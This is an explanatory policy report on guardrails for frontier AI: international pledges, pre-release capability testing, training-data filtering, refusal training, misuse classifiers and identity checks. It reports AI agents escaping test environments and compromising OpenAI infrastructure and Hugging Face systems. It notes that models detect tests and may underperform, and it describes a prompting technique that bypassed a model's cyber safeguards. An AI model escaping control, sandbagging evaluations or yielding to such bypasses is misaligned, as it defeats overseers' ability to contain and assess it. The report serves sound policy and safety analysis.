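# Guardrails for frontier AI and the record of international commitments against its malicious use

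## What is being guarded against, and what counts as a promise kept

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Such models write software, draft letters, digest research papers and carry out long tasks on a computer, and someone who means harm can use every one of those abilities. In response, governments, companies and researchers have proposed guardrails, which are rules, tests, technical barriers or institutions intended to keep a model from causing serious harm. Many of these bodies have also made promises. This report uses "pledge" for a company's voluntary promise and "commitment" for a government's promise, whether political or legally binding.

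Two international texts define frontier AI differently. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Read literally, "today's" sets the threshold at the level of November 2023, so any later model that reaches that level counts, even if such models have become ordinary. Sixteen companies signed a pledge at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Their text, of which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy, omits the word "today's" and covers only frontier models. Under that wording, a model could fall outside the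 pledge as better ones appear, even if it kept all its dangerous abilities.

### Four kinds of malicious use

Malicious use means a person, group or state using an AI model with intent to harm others. It excludes accidents and models that escape their developers' control. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Those are failures of control, which call for partly different remedies.

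Fraud is the most familiar kind of malicious use. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about US$25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Disinformation targets the public. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Malicious use also includes cyberattacks. In September 2025 hackers used the AI company Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state.

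For chemical and biological weapons, the example is a warning rather than an attack. The Commons committee notes that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke in October 2026 of rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. That interest is evidence of intent, but it does not show whether a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

These cases depend on frontier models to different degrees. Cloning a voice or a face takes a specialised and often cheap tool, so guardrails on the most capable models can address only some fraud and disinformation. A long intrusion into a computer network relies much more on the general abilities in which frontier models lead.

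### Where a guardrail can act

Some guardrails are safeguards, the technical and access measures that block misuse of a model or its service. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter between the model and its user. Safeguards work as long as the developer keeps control of the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, after which its developer can no longer control or withdraw it, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. According to the Commons committee, Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open-weight models.

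Providers can also control access through know-your-customer checks, verifying who a user is before granting a service or capability, much as a bank does with a new account holder. Microsoft, in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), wants such checks at several points in the supply chain. Providers would have to establish who is renting computing power at the scale frontier models need, who is getting elevated access to high-risk capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access.

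Guardrails also cover the developer's own conduct. A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities before outsiders can use it. The result matters only if it leads to action. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. AI security institutes, which are government bodies, do some of this testing. Britain founded its institute in 2023, and the American one is called CAISI. The Commons committee points out that the British institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release.

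A government's rules also generally apply only within its borders. Most of the firms that build the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Guardrails between states are meant to close that gap with shared thresholds, common testing standards or a channel for reporting incidents.

### Who can enforce a promise

Company pledges have no dedicated enforcer. The companies at Seoul called their commitments voluntary, and the pressure to keep them comes from the press, customers and staff. In some countries a consumer-protection agency can also pursue a company for misleading public statements, but this covers only deception, so a company can avoid it by announcing that it has changed its mind.

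A government that breaks a political declaration risks its reputation, but no court will hear a case about it. Other signatories can complain, and legislators and voters at home can ask awkward questions. An understanding that leaders reach in a meeting and describe afterwards is weaker still, because there may be no agreed text to check their accounts against.

Regulators and courts can enforce national law with fines and orders. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can fine the providers of general-purpose models. The Commons committee reports that the United Kingdom has no such framework for frontier AI. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and its strength depends largely on the institutions that support it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate in The Hague, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Even when inspectors find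 a breach, the other member states have to decide how to respond.

A binding law can be less clear than a voluntary pledge. The law may require only "appropriate" measures, a term lawyers can dispute for years, while the pledge may call for a specific document by a specific date.

### Three questions to ask of a promise

Was the promise specific enough to check? Did whoever made it take the action? Did the harm fall as a result?

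A promise is specific enough if an outsider could tell whether it was kept. This usually requires a named actor, a definite act, a deadline and some evidence that the promiser does not control. Compliance is whether the promiser did what it promised. Effect is whether the action reduced the harm compared with what would have happened without it, and making that comparison is the main difficulty.

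Larkfield, an invented company, has a model that can imitate voices. In January it pledges to verify, from 1 July, the identity of every customer who uses the voice feature, and to let an outside auditor publish the results, so anyone can check whether it complied. In September the auditor draws 2,000 accounts at random and finds a completed identity check on every one. The sample could have missed a few unverified accounts, but probably no more than one or two in a thousand, so for practical purposes Larkfield has complied.

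Suppose that victims in Larkfield's home country reported £80 million of losses to voice-clone fraud in the half-year before July, and £72 million in the half-year after. These figures do not show how much the pledge reduced losses, if at all. This sort of fraud may have been growing fast, and might have reached £90 million without the identity checks, in which case the checks saved £18 million. Or banks may have begun to delay large transfers that same July, and this alone would have brought losses down to £72 million, in which case the checks saved nothing. The fraudsters may also have switched from Larkfield to an open-weight model, which would reduce misuse of Larkfield's service without making the public any safer.

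If Larkfield had first introduced the checks in a randomly chosen half of its regions, an analyst could have compared losses in the two halves to estimate the checks' effect more easily. Fraudsters might still have shifted their efforts to the regions without checks, making the checks look more effective than they were. Larkfield kept its promise well, but the effect of doing so is unknown, which does not mean there was none.

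Counting incidents does not show whether a safeguard works when the harm is very rare. If a country suffered no biological attack before or after a safeguard was introduced, the safeguard may have stopped one, or none may have been attempted. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools available without it. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary internet search, and 14 in 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is four percentage points. A safeguard that brings the 14 back down to 10 has removed the uplift, at least under the conditions of the experiment.

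### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The participants distinguished intentional misuse from problems of control and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They added that frontier AI might amplify disinformation. The text does not mention fraud or chemical weapons by name, although a passage on deceptive content comes close to covering fraud.

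The governments were much vaguer about what to do about these dangers. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international forums. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international network of research on them, and each develop risk-based policies at home, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged companies to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

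Very little of this passes the test of specificity. No government promised to pass a law, spend a stated sum or keep a dangerous model off the market, and a country that did almost nothing could fairly argue that nothing more was appropriate. The only dated item is a closing line in which the participants look forward to meeting again in 2024, and the Seoul summit followed in May of that year.

The declaration's value was mostly diplomatic, because the United States and China subscribed to the same description of the danger. That agreement did not fully carry over to the AI Seoul Summit, where China is absent from the ministers named in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

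### The main promises, November 2023 to December 2026

The Seoul summit produced three easily confused promises in two days. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement a day later. The third was a pledge by companies, although its title contains the word "commitments". The number of organisations behind it has since grown to 20, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count.

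| Date | Who | What they promised | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration: cooperate to understand and address frontier risks | No; political declaration |
| February 2024 | 20 technology companies, in Munich | Act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections | No; company pledge |
| 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 organisations | Frontier AI Safety Commitments: publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks | No; company pledge |
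| 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration: affirm a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks | No; political declaration |
| 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Seoul Ministerial Statement: develop shared thresholds for severe risks | No; political declaration |
| August 2024 | European Union | AI Act, in force from this date: duties for providers of general-purpose models, among others | Yes; law |
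| November 2024 | United States and China | Leave decisions to use nuclear weapons to humans | No; leaders' understanding |
| September 2025 | California | Senate Bill 53: large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Yes; state law |
| May 2026 | United States and China | Start new talks on AI safety | No; leaders' understanding |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents | No; government announcements |
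| November 2026 | United States and China | Set "minimum guardrails"; keep humans involved in major military decisions | No; leaders' understanding |

Only two entries in the table have the force of law, and both place duties on developers and other companies. The table's promises between states are all political.

The American and Chinese entries rest on little documentation. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* traces the nuclear understanding to a 90-minute meeting in Lima. In May 2026 the two countries agreed on new safety talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, but they signed nothing on guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. A White House fact sheet documents September's incident channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"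 dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish which incidents would count. November's understanding reached the public through television interviews. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), President Trump said of the word "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition", which leaves no way to check compliance. The point about military decisions comes from his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

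### The main guardrail proposals of 2026

The Commons committee's report of 18 November 2026 and a Microsoft document published that December both propose replacing voluntary practice with legal duties. The table sorts their main measures by where they would apply.

| Proposal | Author | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards before an irreversible release | Commons committee | The model |
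| Know-your-customer checks for large-scale computing power and high-risk capabilities | Microsoft | Access |
| Mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release | Microsoft | The developer |
| Statutory access to models, and independent checks of safety claims | Commons committee | The developer |
| Mandatory reporting of serious incidents | Both | The developer |
| Legal power to restrict or halt dangerous models | Both | The developer |
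| A statutory duty to prevent harm, with liability and protection for whistleblowers | Commons committee | The developer |
| Criminal penalties for misusing a model to cause harm | Commons committee | The user |
| An international convention on AI safety | Commons committee | States |
| Compatible testing standards and national contact points for incidents | Microsoft | States |

The overlap is striking because the committee and Microsoft are in such different positions. The committee speaks for a legislature whose country has few frontier developers. Microsoft builds and sells AI, and signed the Seoul pledge in 2024. It now asks for testing that is "mandatory under the rule of law". Such a company may welcome rules that also apply to its rivals. Microsoft also wants industry expertise built into the testing from the start, with governments keeping the final say over the requirements.

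The Commons committee identifies the case that voluntary arrangements handle worst, in which a public body and a company look at the same model and disagree about whether it is safe. Under a pledge, the company decides. Mandatory incident reporting would help with a different problem. Without a dependable count of harms before and after a measure, nobody can estimate its effect, which is why Larkfield's effect is unknown.

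## Testing models for dangerous abilities before release

A pre-release evaluation involves a series of inferences, from a hypothetical crime to a commercial decision about releasing the model. People can reasonably dispute each inference, which is how a company and a public body come to disagree about the same model.

### One threshold, step by step

Testers start with a harm scenario, which has to be concrete enough to show what an attacker would need. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, but "a small gang shuts down a hospital chain's computers without hiring a skilled hacker" works because it includes the skill the gang lacks and a model might supply.

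The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework turns such scenarios into capability thresholds. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For cyberattacks it sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

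Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it can hack one, so they use stand-ins. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. On a cyber range, a simulated network, it has to link several steps together, such as stealing a password, moving to a second machine and copying a database.

If a new model gets through seven of ten simulated networks, the threshold doesn't specify whether seven is enough, or whether a network with no security staff watching the alarms counts as reasonably well defended. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. If they conclude that the model has reached High, they may release it only with safeguards they consider sufficient. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place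 during development. The company that interprets the scores also writes the threshold, picks the tests and earns the revenue from a release.

### Where the chain breaks

A simulated network can be easier to attack than a real one because no defenders respond, or harder because the model gets an hour where a criminal would have weeks. Tests in biology differ even more from the real task, because no responsible tester will have a model help to build a weapon, so researchers run uplift trials on harmless substitutes. Testers have no agreed way to correct for these differences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Under that proposal, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with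 the firms it evaluates.

Drawing out a model's full ability, which testers call elicitation, also takes effort. If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at each hacking task on any one attempt, testers who allow one attempt per task will record a score of about 20%. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A criminal can keep trying for as long as the account stays open. Better tools and instructions can raise the success rate further, sometimes months after release. Even a model that fails all of 20 attempts could have a true success rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing can therefore establish that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't rule out that other testers, or the same testers with a larger budget, would find it.

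A low score is even less reliable if the model detected the test. Evaluations often look artificial, with tidy files and a scenario that leads straight to wrongdoing. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's responses sometimes included remarks that it appeared to be in a test. A model that detects a test might refuse a request it would accept from a customer, or perform below its real ability. Testers can build more realistic scenarios, but more capable models may also get better at detecting tests.

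Companies can also change the threshold. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks for severe harm and left political disinformation to its usage rules. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some revision is sensible, since a company may set its first threshold with a poor understanding of the danger. But outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or responding to competition.

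Testing before release can come too late to prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to allow full testing of cyber risks, which is good practice for drawing out a model's abilities but made the test more dangerous. This was a failure of control, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a spy or rogue employee with access to the same unreleased models could have used those abilities deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders that September for mandatory independent audits and more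 examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

### What the government institutes test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, concentrating on cybersecurity, biological and chemical-weapons risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and some frontier companies had no agreement at all. CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and in September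 2025 it published an evaluation of already released models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role in testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order authorises no mandatory licensing, so developers can decline without breaking any rule. Its benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

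Officials had 60 days to design the scheme. The White House announced on 3 August, two days late, that it had finished, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House had shared high-level details with a handful of technology companies, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the text. There is good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because it prevents outsiders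 from checking whether the companies or the government are following it.

Another weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The paper proposes handing the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

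Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for chemical, biological and cyber abilities and for signs that they could escape human control. It also tries to defeat developers' safeguards. It sees unreleased models only with the developers' consent. Conner also asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access without any decision by the British government.

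### Tests that changed a release

Companies have strengthened the safeguards on some models because of their own tests. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model was this capable, but both treated an unclear result as a reason for caution. This was sensible because a low score on such tests is weak evidence that a model is safe.

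The American government's interventions in June 2026 were less orderly. Within two weeks of the executive order, it stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban". The Commerce Department's export controls also covered Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity. The controls followed Amazon's report of a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. Anthropic said the technique had led the model to find several known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

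How dangerous the bypass was depends on whether other models could already do the same things. Anthropic found that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could locate the same flaws. If so, the bypass gave attackers little additional help. CyberScoop reported that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research, said the researchers had needed "a multistep and manual process" to get Fable 5 to write scripts for testing patches. The government objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken a request to fix the issues seriously enough. Outsiders could not judge which side was right because there was no public threshold for what counted as dangerous.

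The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. For some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, the service would fall back to Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). Some legitimate programmers therefore got a weaker model. It is unknown whether the weeks of restriction prevented an attack.

OpenAI also changed a release that month, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the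 Center for American Progress, a progressive group with quite different politics, called the framework voluntary "in name only". The two cases support the claim that the programme was not voluntary in practice, although the government used export controls and pressure rather than any power in the order itself.

### Who should do the testing

Microsoft would add mandatory government tests to companies' internal evaluations and to assessment by qualified third parties. It wants governments to test models partly because states have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. Microsoft is more tentative about bans. One chapter proposes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but the summary calls only for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put them off-limits. Its firmer proposals are boundaries on AI systems that do AI research autonomously, and a law passed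 in advance that would let governments tighten their requirements gradually. These would begin with more information and testing and could end with restrictions on computing power.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory access to models, evidence of safety before release, and controls on how developers train models and use them internally. It also insists that the government rather than developers should decide which risks are acceptable, and should answer to Parliament. Microsoft's plan also takes some of that decision away from developers by having governments set the standards. Britain could enforce access by making it a condition of selling a model in the country, but a foreign developer might respond by not launching the model there.

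A more detailed American plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, borrows from the regulation of nuclear sites and laboratories. NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels. Each level would have required safeguards, as laboratory biosafety levels do. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it. The document has no named issuer. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), but nothing in the document identifies it as hers.

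A model is harder to grade than a nuclear facility. The Energy Department grades a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. A model's hazard depends on the tools around it and the skill of whoever is using it, so a grade could be out of date within weeks. The plan partly addresses this by placing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models during development. They would see models that companies use internally, which a single test before launch would miss. Bank supervision is one of the plan's precedents, but after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

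Members of Congress have proposed other testers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would assign testing to the Energy Department. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The FRONTIER Act would instead require each very large developer to retain a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the government within 72 hours. Private firms could probably expand faster than a government office, but a verifier who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. A strict licensing authority could reduce that conflict of interest, and the federally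 funded centres would largely avoid it.

### The case against mandatory testing

Delay is the most common objection. Stratfor warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A 30-day review is short compared with the time it takes to build a frontier model, but a backlog at an understaffed agency could make the review much longer. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that outside assessors would add time and expense, but says the research centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This addresses the expense better than the delay, because those staff already have other work.

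Testing could also favour large firms. A company with thousands of employees can absorb the expense and a month without sales more easily than a start-up can. Supporters reply that almost every developer would be exempt. The 2025 Senate bill, for example, covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a limit is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, a dangerous model may fall below the limit.

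The doubt about state expertise is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state AI laws at once, while evaluation methods and certified assessors would take years to build. In the meantime, neither state laws nor federal testing would work. The risk is real, because senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress could avoid the gap by leaving state laws in force until federal testing works.

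More optimistic critics of the current system think the government has made a start. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the executive order's benchmark provides the framework a workable mandatory regime would need. That is true only if the benchmark measures danger well, and outsiders can't check this because it is classified. More funding would also help, and a bipartisan House bill would establish CAISI in law and allocate it $300 million over three years to evaluate frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*.

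The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, and may use them to restrict speech. LawAI draws the opposite lesson from Fable 5. It argues that even if the restriction was justified, the government improvised it from powers that lawmakers never designed for frontier AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly thwart any permit system without a basis in statute, but the administration restricted two releases in June without creating a permit system.

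On that evidence, leaving testing voluntary does not protect companies from political pressure. A statute could protect them better if it set public criteria, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal. Without them, it would strengthen the leverage that the institute fears.

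## Safeguards that block misuse of a released model

A developer may still release a model that tests show could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, if the developer can keep that ability from people who would abuse it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes five current practices. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and by training it further afterwards, which includes teaching it to refuse. They also monitor how people use the model and control who can access it. The fifth practice is evaluation before release, which helps developers design the safeguards and refine them later.

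All of these safeguards also hinder people who mean no harm, and how much they do affects whether a company will keep them on.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, when the developer adjusts its parameters to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. If none of that text explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the model has little to build an explanation from. The developer therefore filters the text before training. A fast filter can search for suspicious terms, and a slower one, often another language model, can then check the documents that contain them and discard the dangerous ones.

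*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering in biology. Researchers trained models on filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, roughly the text of 2,500 books. They resisted better than models with other protections in all but one comparison, and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models were small, though, with about 7 billion parameters.

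Filtering training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later, for example by connecting it to a search engine. It is also hard to correct, because a developer who discovers after launch that the filter missed something may have to retrain the model. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) rates filtering as the most demanding of the main ways to control a model, because it takes very large computing resources and access to the whole training process.

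Among legitimate users, specialists lose the most. No filter can perfectly separate vaccine research from weapons research, so a virologist may get a model permanently weaker in virology, while most other people notice nothing. In cybersecurity the loss is wider, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need models with offensive skills.

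Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. This would be cheaper than retraining the model from scratch, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods can be fragile and can damage the model's other abilities.

### Training a model to refuse

After pre-training, the developer trains the model on harmful and harmless requests, using examples of good and bad responses. Over many rounds, a scoring system shifts the model's responses by rewarding it for declining the harmful requests and answering the rest. This makes the model less likely to reveal dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge is still in the parameters, and a different wording or setting can sometimes bring it out.

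Developers have made models harder to manipulate, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time, so the safeguards would stop most people who try once but only delay someone who keeps trying.

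Refusal training also has to work without reliable information about who is asking. A nurse who asks which common drugs are fatal in combination probably wants to avoid giving them together, but a poisoner could type the same sentence. Training the model to refuse such questions more readily denies the nurse a useful answer, but training it to be more permissive helps the poisoner. Attackers can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

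Biological foundation models, which learn from data such as genetic or protein sequences, cannot refuse harmful requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that they have no representation of a user's intent. Most of their protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

### Monitoring use with classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that scores users' messages and the main model's answers for signs of misuse. When a score passes a cut-off, the service can block the answer, switch to a weaker model or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Anthropic's Fable 5 used the weaker-model option when it returned in July 2026. Providers can also look for unusual patterns across an account's history, which may expose a project that no single message would reveal. Unlike a training-data filter, a classifier is easy to change,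 so a developer can respond quickly to a new attack.

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on these safeguards. In early 2025, its researchers reported that a set of classifiers cut the success rate of a large collection of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. Outsiders can't easily make the same comparison for other developers, because developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, called these measures "nascent".

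Users also give up some privacy. A law firm may not want a provider to store its clients' secrets, let alone have an employee read them because a classifier wrongly flagged them.

Such mistakes are common in absolute terms even when the classifier is very good, because misuse is rare. Suppose that a service handles a billion messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore catches 990 malicious messages and misses 10. But 0.1% of the remaining 999,999,000 messages is 999,999, so it also raises almost exactly a million false alarms. The chance that a flagged message is malicious is

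990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%,

or roughly one in a thousand. If a person spent three minutes on each flag, the review would take about 50,000 hours, the yearly work of nearly 30 full-time staff. If the service blocked every flagged message automatically, it would turn away about a thousand legitimate requests for each malicious one.

A more expensive second check can help because it only has to examine the flagged messages. If it keeps the flag on 95% of the malicious messages and 1% of the innocent ones, about 940 malicious and 10,000 innocent messages remain flagged, so about one flag in twelve is now correct. The second check also clears about 50 malicious messages that the first had caught.

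That improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both react to the name of a pathogen, both will flag the same microbiologist. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 200,000 would remain, and only about one flag in 200 would be right. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the second check more information, such as the rest of the conversation.

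Judging accounts rather than messages also helps less than it first seems to. If every user sends 20 messages, the billion messages come from 50 million accounts, and the 1,000 malicious messages could come from just 50 of them. If the provider investigated every account with at least three flags, it would catch practically all 50 attackers. Only about 56 innocent users would reach three flags if false alarms fell at random, but false alarms collect on people such as toxicologists and security testers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. To tell these users from attackers, the provider needs to know something about who they are.

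### Know-your-customer checks

Before granting access, a provider can ask customers who they are and how they plan to use the model. An individual might show an identity document and explain the intended use, while a company might supply its registration and name its owners. The provider can then limit sensitive abilities to customers who need them for their work. Anthropic used a strict form of this approach when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations.

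In the example, suppose that 90% of the 10,000 remaining false alarms come from verified professionals, so the provider stops flagging verified accounts. If attackers have obtained some of these accounts through theft or false papers and send 5% of the malicious messages from them, those messages now get through.

| Stage | Malicious messages flagged | Innocent messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
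|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check | about 940 | about 10,000 | 8.6% |
| After exempting verified customers | about 893 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Nearly half of the flags are now correct, and the reviewers' work has fallen from 50,000 hours to under 100. But the service misses 107 malicious messages, while the first classifier alone missed 10. The extra 97 misses might be acceptable if they involve fraudulent emails and unacceptable if they involve help with a pathogen, so a provider could exempt verified customers from some checks and keep others for everyone.

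Identity checks may also drive attackers away, which would make the public safer but make the monitoring look less accurate. If half of the attackers gave up, about 447 flagged messages would be malicious, and the share of correct flags would fall from 47% to 31%.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most consequential layer because it determines whether the later safeguards can be enforced. For example, at the 6.7% success rate per attempt from the ten-attempt figure, an attacker needs about 15 attempts on average. Banning the attacker after each failure achieves little if new accounts are free and anonymous, but if every account requires a verified identity, the attacker needs about 15 identities.

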